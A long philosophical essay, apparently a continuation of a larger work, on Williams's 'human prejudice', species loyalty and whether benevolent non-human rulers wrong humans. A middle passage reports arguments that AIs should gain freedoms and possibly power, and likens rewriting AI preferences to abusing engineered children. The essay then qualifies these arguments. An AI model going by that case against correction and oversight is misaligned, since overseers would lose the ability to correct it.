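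Grau replies that this changes the subject. Williams wanted to know whether someone who believes in universal moral principles could use them to justify resistance, without appealing to loyalty to humans. Anyone who tells her that she may set morality aside to save herself concedes that her principles don't justify it. On the moral question itself, Savulescu comes close to agreeing with the collaborators. He accepts that smarter people have more of a right to live, and says that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

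This is a fair criticism of Savulescu, though not of the collaborator who refuses on principle to let the aliens kill innocent persons of any species. If the non-human government is good, ordinary self-interest also gives the residents no reason to want a change, since they would gain nothing from it. Savulescu could extend self-interest to this case, because his account of it also includes what people care about and how they want their lives to go. A resident who cares intensely about human self-rule would then have a self-interested reason to want it. But someone who cares intensely about having rulers of his own race would have the same kind of reason, and nobody would think that this alone gave him a grievance.

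### Must a reason start from what people care about?

Much of the dispute between Savulescu and Williams is about where reasons come from. Williams held that all reasons for action are *internal*, meaning that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motivations she already has. Suppose a man has never thought about his sick neighbour, but would find that he wanted to visit her if he pictured her day clearly. On Williams's view, he already has a reason to visit. Williams counted much more than desires among these motivations. He included emotional patterns, habits of evaluation, projects and, importantly here, personal loyalties.

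Species loyalty could be a reason on this account, because most people already have some feeling for other humans. After a little reflection, they would also care what becomes of humanity.

Savulescu rejects Williams's defense of the human prejudice. He says we have a reason to relieve someone's pain because pain is bad, not because we disapprove of that person's being in pain. Reasons of this kind are *external*, meaning that they hold whatever the agent cares about. Savulescu writes that "anything goes" if we accept Williams's kind of defense. He argues that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to care about them, and that anyone who cared about something, whatever it was, would thereby have a good reason to care about it.

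Grau replies that Savulescu describes a cruder theory than Williams held. On Williams's theory, an indifferent parent may still have a reason to care about his child, if reflection and imagination could bring him to care. Grau also thinks that winning this argument would not help Savulescu much, because if external reasons exist, humans might have one to care about humanity. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a parent has an external reason to care about his child without an argument that would also apply to the species. Savulescu doesn't offer a separate proof that there are external reasons to value rationality or the other capacities that personists admire.

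The second reply is better. The first only narrows the objection, because a parent could be so cold that no sound deliberation would lead him to care, and Williams has to say that this parent has no reason to care. His view is also awkward for the complaint. Some people feel nothing for humanity as such, and perhaps no amount of clear thinking would change that. They would then have no reason to be loyal to their species. Most human beings would have such a reason, but it would depend on what each of them is like, so they could not all have it simply because they are human.

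Internal reasons alone don't separate species loyalty from racism either. Williams can say that racists rely on false beliefs, which sound deliberation would remove. That reply probably covers most actual racists, but not a man who believes nothing false about other races and simply prefers his own.

The same disagreement lies behind the argument over the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who knows of all the suffering in the world and cares equally about all of it. Utilitarians use him to correct our bias towards those close to us. Williams argued that taking on all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that this argument works only against people who want to minimise suffering and ignore happiness, which Singer has never done. Grau replies that happiness would be little consolation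 to a mind overwhelmed by that suffering, and compares the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to found a happy world on the torture of one child. He concedes that declining to create a world differs from destroying one that exists. Utilitarians could answer Williams more simply by treating the observer as a method of adding up suffering and happiness rather than as someone who feels them.

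People can judge humans to be no more important than other creatures and still be judging as humans. This reply to Williams appears in *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of course notes on his essay. Williams often writes as if anyone who rejects the human privilege must be judging humanity from a standpoint outside it. But compassion is a human sentiment, as he himself insists, and so is fairness. A collaborator who sides with the aliens out of fairness need not believe in a cosmic scale of importance. She may care more about fairness than about her species, and nothing in Williams's account of reasons shows that she is mistaken.

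### Trusting the feeling

If neither side can appeal to anything beyond what people care about, the dispute may be a conflict between intuitions. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested something similar about animals. He admits that only intuition may support the view that it matters who has a pain, so that a human being's pain counts for more than an equal pain in a dog. He doesn't wholly endorse this view, but he also sees nothing except intuition to support Singer's line between creatures that can feel and things that can't. He thinks racism and sexism are different because they depend on false claims of fact.

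Hopster disagrees, for two reasons. First, giving equal weight to like interests fits values that people already hold in high regard, such as fairness and non-discrimination. Kagan's alternative has no such support, and a racist could copy it by saying that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. Second, Hopster thinks that some intuitions are more trustworthy than others. A *debunking argument* tries to show that the process that produced an intuition has nothing to do with its truth, so people would have the intuition whether or not it was true. Moral reactions based on disgust are a common target, since disgust evolved to keep us away from bad food and parasites. Hopster thinks intuitions that favour our own species are another promising target, because they are so convenient for us. He cites evidence that people who hold them more strongly also tend to be more racist, sexist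 and homophobic. He also mentions François Jaquet's proposal that speciesist belief comes partly from the discomfort of people who eat meat, though he doesn't think Jaquet has shown that this is the main cause.

This evidence concerns our treatment of animals, and it applies poorly to non-human rulers. People who eat meat benefit from putting humans above animals, but most residents would gain nothing from replacing a courteous alien magistrate with a human one, so their objection to the alien isn't obviously self-serving. It may still come from a general tendency to favour one's own group, and the correlation with racism gives some reason to suspect so. But people's preference for their own children has a similar explanation, since it helps them pass on their genes, and few of us conclude that parental love is a prejudice. To decide which attachments are still justified once their origins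 are explained, we need some account of what makes an attachment worth having.

### How close is a fellow human?

McMahan offers part of such an account. In seven years as Williams's student, he heard Williams disparage vegetarians but never dared to ask why. He assumed there must be good arguments, and used to tell people so. When he finally read the lecture, he was disappointed but, given his own views, also greatly relieved.

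McMahan argues that special relationships strengthen our reasons to benefit and protect others, but make no comparable difference to our reasons not to harm them. He thinks he has much stronger reason to help his own child than to help a stranger, but that his reason not to kill the stranger is no weaker than his reason not to kill his child. Sharing a species might therefore justify doing more for a severely impaired human being than for an animal with similar mental capacities, but it couldn't justify tormenting the animal.

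McMahan adds that some relationships matter more than others. He thinks being someone's parent matters enormously, but being their fellow citizen matters little, at least between individuals, because he has no significantly stronger reason to help an unknown compatriot than an unknown foreigner. Williams never said how important sharing a species is by comparison. McMahan thinks it is clearly among the least important relationships, along with sharing a race.

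Williams's defenders can reply that McMahan takes the lecture to be a case for eating meat, while Grau reads it as compatible with a sincere concern for animals. They can add that McMahan states the comparison with race without arguing for it. When he says that partiality should match the "objective moral significance" of a relationship, he assumes the kind of measure Williams rejected. But Grau doesn't supply a different measure. He says that being human can count morally, and expressly leaves aside when and how much it should count. A defender who leaves that open can't rule out McMahan's answer that it should count hardly at all.

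The distinction between helping and harming limits what the resisters can justify by loyalty to their species. If that loyalty gives them reasons only to benefit other humans, it might justify refusing to serve in the non-human administration or campaigning for human candidates. It would not be enough to justify blowing up the administration's offices if the officials have done nothing to deserve it. But withholding a benefit can also be wrong. We condemn an employer who hires only people of his own race, even though he is withholding a benefit from the others and harming nobody in McMahan's sense.

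### Partiality for humanity

The most developed middle position is, surprisingly, one that Savulescu himself co-wrote. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) look for the best argument for people who oppose radical changes to human nature. They still think Williams failed to distinguish the human prejudice from racism, since racists could also have treated race as a basic reason that needs no support. But they think a modest loyalty to one's species may have a better basis.

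The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we may want to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. His example is a college that teaches only undergraduates. Admitting doctoral students would improve the teaching, but a long-serving professor might reasonably oppose it because it would change what the college is. Cohen thought we have a similar reason to keep human beings roughly as they are, faults included, partly because "they are us".

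Taken alone, those words could also come from a racist, so Pugh and his colleagues use Thomas Hurka's account of partiality towards one's nation. It requires that the people involved share a history and that this history has produced something good. A man has no reason to be partial to a perfect replica of his wife, because he has no past with the replica. Former SS men share a past, but it was evil, so it gives them no claim on one another's loyalty. Most compatriots never meet, but together they may have built something like a national health service, and Hurka thinks this can support a weaker partiality between them.

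The authors think humanity could pass both tests. Humans have together produced science, art and a great deal of welfare, and most people believe this outweighs the evil humans have done. Chimpanzees share some of our biological history and dogs some of our cultural history, but only other humans share the part in which we developed the capacities that make us persons. Their companion article, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), adds that a person's life would lose some of its meaning if she were cut off from the common human enterprise of exchanging ideas and ideals.

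Two more burning-building cases show how much this partiality permits. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human being or a benevolent extraterrestrial who is fully a person, and the authors think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, both are persons, and the authors find it plausible that you may save the human, with species as the tie-breaker. The book chapter ranks species very low, suggesting that reasons based on what a being is like in itself may take *lexical* priority, meaning that partiality counts only when those reasons leave the choice undecided. The authors quote McMahan, who would allow us to do at most "marginally more" for members of our own species.

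The article even suggests that if we could save only one, we might be permitted to save humanity rather than an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point", though it doesn't say where that point is. It compares this with putting one's family first. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that partiality is weaker than the reasons that personhood provides, since the more valuable civilisation is presumably full of persons.

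Even the weak version has a problem with its basis for partiality. Pugh and colleagues appeal to both cultural and biological history, but the silicon people share all of the first and none of the second. If we would rescue a silicon neighbour from a fire as readily as a carbon one, shared biology adds nothing to the case for partiality, which then rests on having made a culture together. It also isn't clear that the account picks out the species as the group we may favour. In *Animal Rights Debate between Peter Singer & Richard Posner*, Posner, an American judge, defended our preference for humans over animals as a brute fact about social creatures who "prefer our own". But he thought that for most people the largest group they feel for in this way is the nation. Pugh and colleagues report that two of the philosophers they draw on, John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, doubt whether partiality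 for humanity makes sense. They admit that if those doubts are right, such partiality may just be speciesism.

### Fairness to the newcomers

Some people now defend a form of the collaborators' view in arguments about AI. They distinguish a violent loss of human power from a peaceful one. In the peaceful case, nobody attacks or robs anyone and humans keep their legal rights, but AIs come to hold most of the wealth, prestige and decision-making authority. The defenders compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when landowning aristocracies lost their dominance as a class within a century or two, but many individual landowners did well out of the new industries.

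The defenders argue that what a mind is made of shouldn't matter morally. We let human children grow up, gain the freedoms of adults and use them to become powerful. If an AI had an equally sophisticated mind and preferences of its own, we would need a better reason to deny it the same freedoms than that it isn't biological. The defenders also ask us to imagine parents who genetically engineer children to serve them. The law protects these children from abuse, but they aren't allowed to live for themselves, and if they develop unwanted preferences, someone rewrites those preferences. Most of us would find that horrifying, and the defenders think current plans for keeping AIs obedient closely resemble it. They accept that caution is sensible, because we have long experience of children and very little of AIs, and they would extend freedoms step by step.

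This argument appeals to fairness, whereas Bentham's Bulldog's case for a handover appeals to the number of beings who would benefit. It is the same as Savulescu's silicon case, except that the silicon people are new and everyone knows what they are. That difference matters if loyalty depends on a shared past, but it matters less if the issue is whether the AIs are treated fairly, since newcomers can be treated unfairly as easily as old neighbours.

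The argument supports freedom for AIs better than it supports rule by them. A grown child acquires power over other adults only by winning offices that they could have won too, under laws that they share in making. Letting an AI own property and pursue its own projects doesn't commit anyone to obeying it. The argument also depends on AIs having minds that matter morally. Its defenders expect that advanced AIs will, reasoning that consciousness is widespread among animals and that acting intelligently in the world takes the sort of abilities that seem to produce it. If they are right, a voter who reserves offices for humans excludes other persons because of what they are. If AIs don't have such minds, her preference for human officials is unfair to nobody and needs much less defence.

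### What a loyal resident may do

None of these critics shows that a resident does wrong merely by preferring human government when nothing else is at stake. Even Savulescu, the most determined of them, has endorsed the view that one may save a human from a fire ahead of an equally deserving alien, and it would be odd to permit that but forbid the preference for human government. The two countries are designed to be equally good, and even the weakest version of partiality permits a preference between equal options. So species loyalty is probably permissible, at least when people act on it to choose between equally good arrangements.

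Ties are rare outside thought experiments. Suppose the non-human health ministry would prevent ten thousand deaths a year that the human one would not. A voter who rejects it out of loyalty to humanity is asking ten thousand human beings a year to die for that loyalty. Under the lexical version, she plainly may not reject it. Under the stronger version, whether she may depends on where the unspecified point lies, but it is hard to believe that it lies beyond ten thousand lives when loyalty secures only that the officials are human.

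The fire example also favours loyalty more than most political cases do. In an emergency someone has to choose whom to save, and we forgive people for choosing those they feel close to. We are much less forgiving about public appointments, where we expect officials to set aside personal ties. A mayor may love his cousin, but he may not make him head of the fire brigade for that reason. If non-human persons already live in the country and want to serve in its government, excluding them out of species loyalty looks more like appointing the cousin than like choosing whom to rescue. The case for loyalty is better when the non-humans come from elsewhere and the residents are deciding whether to let them govern at all. Even then, only the residents are permitted to favour their own species, and whether that permission places any duty on the would-be rulers is a separate question.

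## Does a reason to resist show that one is wronged?

A woman who has long supported a football club has reasons that her neighbours lack, such as reasons to travel to away matches and to hope that the other side plays badly. But the other side has no duty to lose. If they win fairly, she may be miserable, but they owe her no apology, and it would be strange for her to offer them forgiveness. Their duty not to cheat comes from the rules of the game and would be the same if her club had no supporters.

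Loyalty to the species may work the same way. Even if the residents of the country with non-human officials are entitled to side with human beings, it doesn't follow that the officials have failed them. A defender of the complaint has to find something the officials owe the residents and have not given them.

The fan might have a real grievance against the club's owner. If the owner sells the ground for housing and moves the team to a distant city, the supporters will say that he has wronged them, and many people who don't care about football would agree, even if he broke no rule. Unlike the rival team, he controls something the supporters have organized their weekends around. Rulers have that sort of control over much of people's lives, so the non-human officials may be more like the owner than like the rivals. This is probably the best way to defend the complaint, but it needs some account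 of how one being comes to owe another anything, especially when they belong to different species.

### What reason would an alien have?

Williams's theory that reasons start from what a person already cares about makes it harder to show that people with a reason to resist are wronged. The theory supports the resisters' claim to have such a reason, but it supports the aliens just as much, because they have no reason to let humans govern themselves if nothing they care about would lead them, on reflection, to do so.

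Stephen Darwall's claims in *Bipolar Obligation* (2013), combined with Williams's theory, suggest that aliens with good reason to govern humans, and no reason to step aside, wrong nobody by governing. Darwall doesn't combine the two himself. He argues that an act that wrongs someone is also morally wrong, other things being equal, and that an act is morally wrong only if the agent would be to blame for doing it without an excuse. He adds that we can't coherently blame someone while accepting that he had sufficient reason to do what he did. If the aliens have such a reason to govern, they are not to blame for governing, and so they wrong nobody by it.

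Williams's managers are benevolent, so one who clearly pictured what self-rule meant to people might want to step aside and leave it to them. But then humans would have a complaint only against kind rulers. They would have none against a cold, scrupulously fair administrator whom no amount of reflection could bring to care about human loyalties.

A defender could drop Williams's theory and say that human identity gives everyone a reason to resist, whatever they care about. But they couldn't support that claim with Williams's defence of species loyalty, because it appeals only to what matters to humans.

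### The tiger and the Helots

Williams quotes Stirner on a conflict with a tiger in which neither side has a complaint. Stirner says that the tiger is in the right and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Stirner distrusted the whole idea of right. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels mockingly quote him as calling it a "fixed idea", a thought that people have produced and can no longer control.

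If the resisters are like Stirner, they can have good reason to fight without being wronged. Williams doesn't draw this conclusion. In *The Human Prejudice* he points out that Stirner's remark is about a tiger and a matter of life and death, and he goes on to harder cases. He never says whether the benevolent managers, unlike the tiger, owe us anything.

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, asks when his Basic Legitimation Demand, a demand for justification, arises. He says it is enough that people who use force on others also claim it would be wrong to fight back, for instance by resenting resistance or rallying others against it. He contrasts this with ancient Sparta's treatment of the Helots, the people it had enslaved. The Spartans openly regarded the Helots as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them on taking office.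 The Helots' revolts were therefore simply attempts to fight back. Williams thinks that slavery of this kind surely violates rights, but the Spartans did not claim authority over the Helots and so did not owe them the justification that a government owes its subjects.

The non-human officials think that a resident who builds without permission is breaking the law, whereas a tiger doesn't think this of the man with the stick. They expect her to pay the fine both because she ought to and because they can make her. On Williams's account, they therefore owe a justification to her and to every other resident. This duty to particular people arises from the officials' claim to authority, regardless of how the residents feel about the officials' species.

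Williams denies that this demand comes from a morality that is prior to politics. His critics suspect that he relies on moral claims anyway, and *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall 2015) defends him against this objection. If Williams is right, even aliens who shared none of our moral ideas would face the demand as soon as they began giving orders and calling disobedience wrong.

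However, the officials owe the residents a justification, and they may have one. Williams adds that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the power it is meant to justify. The managers therefore can't cite the contentment of people whose prejudices they have removed. This condition doesn't count against officials who have left the residents' minds alone and can explain why their government keeps order and treats people fairly. A resident may accept the whole explanation and still wish for human rulers. Williams says that a political decision does not in itself mean that the losing side was wrong, only "that they have lost". The resident is then in roughly the same position as the football fan whose team has lost, who may be disappointed without having been wronged.

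### Lombards and Schlombards

Aliens can owe humans a justification only if members of different species can owe each other things. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, the philosopher Michael Thompson asks what makes this possible between any two agents. He compares a lawsuit, in which the plaintiff claims that the defendant has wronged her, with a criminal trial, in which a guilty verdict means only that the defendant has broken the law. In the criminal case, a rare bird or an old building could have been in the victim's place, and Thompson calls whatever occupies that place "raw materials" for wrongdoing. An alien who mistreated humans might be doing wrong with humans as the raw materials, without wronging any of them.

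On Thompson's account, two agents can wrong each other only if each belongs to a group whose members typically come to understand what they owe one another. They must also share this understanding, and not by accident. Thompson imagines two peoples, the Lombards and the Schlombards, who live on opposite sides of the Alps, have never had any contact, and happen to have identical languages and laws. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet in the mountains and perform the ritual that seals a contract, and each believes he has bound himself to the other. Thompson thinks both are mistaken, because one was relying on Lombard law and the other on Schlombard law, and no law covers them both.

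Humans and aliens who met for the first time might have equally similar ideas of justice and be no better placed to wrong each other. Thompson considers three things that could put two agents in that position: a shared practice, a shared life form and shared personhood.

David Hume thought that justice rests on shared practices, much as the rules of chess do. On his view, humans and aliens can't wrong each other when they first meet, because they have no practice in common. Thompson allows that practices could later grow up between species, and residents who have argued with officials before the same tribunals for years presumably share one with them. But a practice makes an act wrong only if it forbids that act. Checkmating your opponent doesn't wrong her, because the rules of chess allow it. Similarly, if the constitution doesn't reserve any office for humans, a non-human magistrate who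 follows it doesn't wrong anyone on this view.

Thompson rejects Hume's view that justice holds only between people who share a practice. He imagines a benevolent imperialist who, out of the deepest sympathy, kills a few stubborn outsiders so that he can bring his more advanced practices to their many compatriots. On Hume's view, the imperialist has done the dead no injustice, which Thompson thinks we cannot bear to believe. The human residents might welcome this objection, because Williams's managers have a similar project, though they are gentler than the imperialist, and on Hume's view the residents would have no complaint against them on the day the managers arrived.

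Aristotle held that justice belongs to human nature, and Thompson thinks the philosopher Philippa Foot held a similar view. On this account, a human being who never learns to see others as people he can wrong has failed to develop properly, much like one who never learns a language. People who share no customs can therefore still wrong each other. Thompson's example is Stalin, who is said to have had the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine shot, and who wronged them even if Soviet law allowed it.

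This view can't support the complaint that non-human rule wrongs humans, even though it makes being human matter more to justice than any other view does. It holds that only beings who share a life form can wrong one another, and aliens don't share ours. Even exact replicas of human beings wouldn't share it if they had evolved separately on another planet. An alien who tortured a resident would be cruel but not unjust to her. Thompson says the Aristotelian can only plead that other virtues might protect aliens from us at a first meeting. We would have to rely on the same virtues in aliens to protect us from them.

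The Aristotelian view still allows a complaint against other humans. The people who invited the aliens to govern, or who now serve them, share a life form with the residents, so they can wrong the residents. This fits Williams's choice of the word "collaborators". But the residents would still have to show that their neighbours owed it to them to keep human government.

On the view that Thompson associates with Kant, people can wrong each other because they are persons who reason about what to do, whatever their species. Of the three views, only this one allows that aliens could wrong us the moment they landed. Thompson objects that reasoning creatures might evolve separately on many planets, and any match between their ideas of right would be a coincidence, as it was in the Alps. Kant could reply that a single moral law operates in every reasoning being. Thompson admits that his only objection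 to this reply is a "mild naturalism", but he thinks many modern Kantians want Kant's conclusion without the metaphysics that supports it. He finds a serious objection to each of the three views and doesn't choose between them.

### What would the magistrate feel guilty about?

Darwall, who discusses Thompson's essay, explains shared personhood through how people hold each other to account. To owe someone something is to be answerable to her for it. She has the authority to demand it, to resent not getting it, and to release you from owing it. Darwall borrows an imaginary society from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, where everyone agrees that it is wrong to step on people's feet unless they don't mind. People there consider what others want, much as they might consider the weather, but nobody can give or refuse permission. On Darwall's view, they understand wrongdoing but have no idea of wronging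 someone.

In *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM, Darwall says that people who make agreements and hold each other to them presuppose that they share a basic authority to make demands. The non-human officials seem to presuppose it too, since they address orders to residents as people who can see that the orders are legitimate, and they answer when residents challenge them. Thompson might still ask whether two species that evolved separately could mean the same thing by "authority". That would be a good question at a first meeting, but it matters less in a country where both have learned the word in the same courtrooms.

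Darwall's account also implies that non-human officials can't show that they have a right to give orders merely by pointing to good results. A review of his book, *The Second Person Standpoint*, explains the account with the case of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. The private's reason to obey lies in the sergeant's authority and doesn't depend on any good the push-ups will do. But the same limit applies to human officials, and the argument gives no reason to think that authority is harder for one species to acquire than for another.

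If officials and residents can hold each other to account, the residents can have complaints, but that doesn't show that they have a complaint about being governed by non-humans. Darwall asks what it would take for Robert Mugabe, as ruler of Zimbabwe, to acknowledge the complaints of the dissidents he had mistreated. Listening to them wouldn't be enough, because he could do that without accepting anything they said. He would have to accept that their resentment was justified, which Darwall thinks means feeling guilty. We can apply the same test to a conscientious non-human magistrate by asking what he might feel guilty about. He can't help being non-human, so if he has done anything to feel guilty about, it is taking the job or keeping it.

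According to Darwall, guilt of this kind involves blaming oneself as anyone in the moral community could. If that community includes persons of every species, an alien with no stake in the country should be able to second the residents' complaint. She could much more easily second "he ruled without regard for what these people live for" than "he isn't one of us". It is hard to see how she could second the latter except as a general principle that every species should have rulers of its own kind, and she would then want to know what supports that principle.

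### Respect for what people live by

This suggests a better version of the complaint, which is that anyone who governs persons owes respect to the attachments that shape their lives, and being human is one of these attachments. Many states already accept a duty of this kind towards religion and culture. A decent secular state doesn't hold its only civil service examination on Yom Kippur, and it tries to make room in its cemeteries for the customs of different faiths. Even an official who believes in none of these religions owes their followers this consideration, because religion shapes their lives and his decisions can disrupt those lives.

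This version addresses several earlier difficulties. The officials don't have to share the residents' loyalty or think that humanity matters from a non-human standpoint. Their duty comes from governing, so it is like the club owner's and unlike the rival team's. Williams's theory of reasons is also less of an obstacle. It may still excuse an alien who cares nothing for persons, but the officials in this country are fair by stipulation and already care about treating people properly.

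It also explains how people could be wronged without being harmed. *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them* argues that we wrong people when we fail to treat their status as moral agents as a source of strict limits on what we may do. Suppose a non-human governor runs the hospitals very well but has never wondered what it is like for people to have someone like him in charge. On this account, he could have wronged them even if every patient went home healthy. The paper also argues that the main purpose of righting a wrong is to counterbalance the neglect, rather than to assign responsibility for damage. This fits the residents' case, because they would find it hard to put a figure on their losses.

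Williams might have doubted that aliens owe us this much, since he thought they might not have to tolerate our prejudices. But he had in mind prejudices that make a society unstable and unjust, so the officials can't use this excuse to disregard an attachment that doesn't have those effects.

A drawback of this repair is that it makes species identity only one protected attachment among many. A resident who is devoted to her church but indifferent to her species has a claim to respect for the church, but none on account of being human. If another resident cares more about his valley than about humanity, the officials would owe more consideration to the valley. These people have this protection because they are persons with lives of their own, so an alien minority under a human government would have the same protection for its attachment to its own species.

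### Monarchists and rabbis

A government can usually respect people's attachments without letting those attachments determine who governs. A republic, for example, offends a devoted monarchist's deepest loyalty simply by existing. It owes her the freedom to hang portraits of the old king and to campaign for a restoration, but few people would say that it also owes her a king. If it did, it would presumably owe her republican neighbour a president, and no government could avoid wronging one of them. By the same reasoning, non-human officials would have to leave people free to be proud of their species and to campaign for human rule, but they would not have to resign.

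A defender can reply that species is different because everyone in the country is human. Appointing human officials would therefore favour no resident over another, whereas restoring the king means taking sides between them. But some residents may not care whether humans govern them, and others may prefer the aliens, perhaps because the last human government persecuted their families. The reply works only where nearly all residents are attached to human government. Even then, their claim rests on their all wanting the same thing, so a country of Catholics could make the same claim against a scrupulously fair Protestant governor.

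A better objection to the comparison with the monarchist is that some attachments do concern who holds a particular post. Suppose a state appoints an unbelieving scholar as rabbi to a congregation that does not want him. He knows the law better than his predecessor did, and his sermons are excellent. The state has still wronged the congregation, because part of the point of having a rabbi is that he shares the faith he teaches.

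Some public offices may be like the rabbi's. People may reasonably feel that whoever lays the wreath at the war memorial or speaks for the nation after a disaster has to be someone who could have been among the dead. If so, a non-human government that respected the residents would leave such posts to humans. This is much harder to believe about the planning office. People want their planning applications decided promptly and fairly, and a non-human can do that without pretending to be anything else. So the comparison with the rabbi supports reserving some offices for humans, but not banning non-human rule.

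The duty of respect therefore mainly forbids careless non-human rule. Williams's managers violate it because they treat people's peculiarities as a fault to remove. Officials would also violate it if they abolished human holidays for efficiency, or never asked what the residents thought of having them in office. Officials who asked, took the answer seriously and adjusted how they governed would seem to have done most of what the duty requires.

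The hardest case for these careful officials is one in which nothing would be lost if they stepped aside. Suppose an equally good human government is ready to take over tomorrow, and nearly all the residents badly want it to. The non-human officials know this but stay because they enjoy the work. They can't defend staying by saying that they govern well, since the human government would too. A resident could fairly tell them, "You knew what this meant to us, and you had no need to stay." This is a genuine complaint, and governing well does not answer it. But she could make the same complaint to a human governor from overseas, so it does not depend on the officials being non-human.

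## Rule by outsiders: nations, colonies and collective self-government

People have often objected to a governor from overseas even when he governed them well, and many philosophers think they were right. Whether people could object in the same way to a good alien governor depends on why good foreign rule is wrong. If it is wrong because the ruler is not one of the people he rules, alien rule looks like an extreme case of the same wrong. If it is wrong because of how he came to power or what he denies people, his foreignness may not be part of the explanation, and an alien's species may not be either.

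Colonial rule brought massacre, forced labour and theft, and some philosophers ask what would be wrong with a colony that had none of these. *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) argues that this question, about what is wrong with colonialism *per se*, is separate from the question of what its fundamental wrong is. Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan had argued that the fundamental wrong is that colonialism denies autonomy to the colonized, and they criticized earlier writers for identifying something else. According to the paper, those writers were asking the *per se* question. We need to ask the same question about non-human rulers who are kind by stipulation.

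### Six features of a people

Only some kinds of group have a claim to govern themselves. In *National Self-Determination*, Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz (1990) begin with groups that obviously have no such claim, such as people who read fiction and supporters of Tottenham's football club. They compare these with nations to identify six features, and call a group with all six an *encompassing group*. Some religious groups, social classes and racial groups qualify as well as nations, though Margalit and Raz do not think that every such group should have a state.

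Humanity clearly has two of the features. People belong to an encompassing group because of who they are, not what they achieve. An Irishman, for example, doesn't have to work at being Irish, though he may have to work at being a good Irishman. Being human depends even less on achievement, since a foreigner can gradually become Irish but an alien can't become human. The group must also be anonymous, meaning too large for all its members to know one another, and humanity has eight billion members.

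Humanity meets the condition of a common culture least well. Margalit and Raz mean a culture that covers many important parts of life, typically with its own language, cooking, architecture and holidays, though no single item is essential. Humans share no single language or cuisine. Margalit and Raz also require that children who grow up in the group absorb its culture, so that it shapes their tastes, the careers open to them and the way they treat strangers. If a couple in Lisbon adopted an alien child, she would grow up with Portuguese tastes and Portuguese jokes, and it is hard to say what else she would have picked up from humanity as a whole.

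Humans may share a common culture that we can't see because we have nothing to compare it with. To an official from another planet, weddings in Lagos and Lisbon might look like trivial variants of one peculiar custom. But Margalit and Raz care about culture because it gives people goals and options, and a common human culture would not provide these on its own, since people can only marry according to some particular custom.

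Mutual recognition is harder to apply to humanity. For Margalit and Raz, people belong to an encompassing group partly because other members accept them, and someone whom the others reject is at best a marginal member. Humans do recognize one another at a glance, but being human doesn't depend on it. A slave whose owner denied that he was human was still human, and it matters a great deal that he was. The everyday concept of a human being that Grau defends against the biological one may be closer to what Margalit and Raz describe, but then other people could refuse someone membership of humanity.

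Membership in an encompassing group must also matter to people's identity. It is one of the first things people use to identify one another, and so it shapes how they understand themselves. Being human rarely works like that, because everyone we meet is human, but it might begin to if the officials we dealt with were not. Non-human rule could therefore help to create the group whose claim to self-government it violates. Similarly, many people in West Africa came to think of themselves as Nigerian partly because one British administration governed them all, and their claim to independence was no weaker because that identity was recent.

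### Who is to decide?

Even if humanity passes this test, now or later, Margalit and Raz would still deny that having its own government is valuable in itself. They accept most of the argument that a group needs its own state because membership is part of people's personality and people need to express it in public life, including politics. But they point out that people can express their membership, and fight politically for their group's interests, in a state they share with other groups. In their view, when a group does need its own state, this is because groups without one are often persecuted, despised or neglected, and their members suffer for it.

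The non-human officials do none of these things, so most of this case disappears. Some of it remains, because Margalit and Raz think that in matters of respect and dignity, feeling humiliated damages a person's well-being whether or not the feeling is justified. If residents felt humiliated whenever an alien official stamped their papers, this would count in favour of human government even though nobody meant to humiliate them. But it would count as a harm, and one that a human official could also cause.

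The right to self-determination gives the residents a better complaint. Margalit and Raz distinguish this right from the value of self-government. The right determines who decides whether a territory governs itself, and a group with this right may choose independence even when independence is a mistake. A non-human government could therefore govern very well and still wrong the residents, without harming them, by refusing to let them decide whether to keep it.

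Margalit and Raz put several conditions on the right. The group must form a substantial majority in the territory, and an overwhelming majority of its members must have a settled wish for independence, for the sake of the group's prosperity and self-respect. Wanting to keep its uranium mines for itself would not have given the right to Katanga, the province that broke away from the Congo in 1960. The new state must also be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights, and it must take care not to do grave damage to other countries. Margalit and Raz admit that this makes the group a judge in its own cause, and they would much prefer an impartial tribunal if there were one that could enforce its rulings. Tribunals run by the non-human government would not be impartial, since that government is a party to the dispute.

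If non-humans governed the whole Earth, humanity would easily meet the majority condition. In a single country, the right belongs to the people who live there, and it can conflict with species loyalty. Suppose one nation voted overwhelmingly for non-human officials and the rest of humanity was appalled. Margalit and Raz discuss a similar case. English people may want to belong to Great Britain and not just to England, but they can have that only if the Scots willingly cooperate, and wanting it gives them no right to stop Scotland from leaving. By the same reasoning, people elsewhere who wanted every human to live under human rule would have no right to overturn the vote.

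Margalit and Raz might have objected to all of this. They assume a world of nations and tribes, and say it is pointless to speculate about a world with a different basic social make-up, because such facts are part of what makes up morality. On that view, we can't use their checklist to work out what human beings could claim in a world that contained other kinds of person. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to anyone on either side who uses the history of nations in this argument.

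### The second husband

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi thinks we can explain what is wrong with colonialism, even when it is benign, without relying on nations or territorial rights. She avoids territorial rights because colonizers found them so useful. The eighteenth-century jurist Vattel, for example, called European colonies in North America lawful because, he claimed, the inhabitants had roamed over the land more than they had lived on it.

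On Ypi's account, colonizers do wrong by creating and maintaining a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. They can do this by imposing the rules in the first place, or through the content of the rules. She illustrates the difference with a forced marriage. Suppose your parents force you to marry a man who drinks, hardly listens to you and rules the household harshly. They realize their mistake, end the marriage and force you to marry someone richer, handsomer and more sophisticated. The second husband is better, but you still had no say in whom you married or how the two of you would live.

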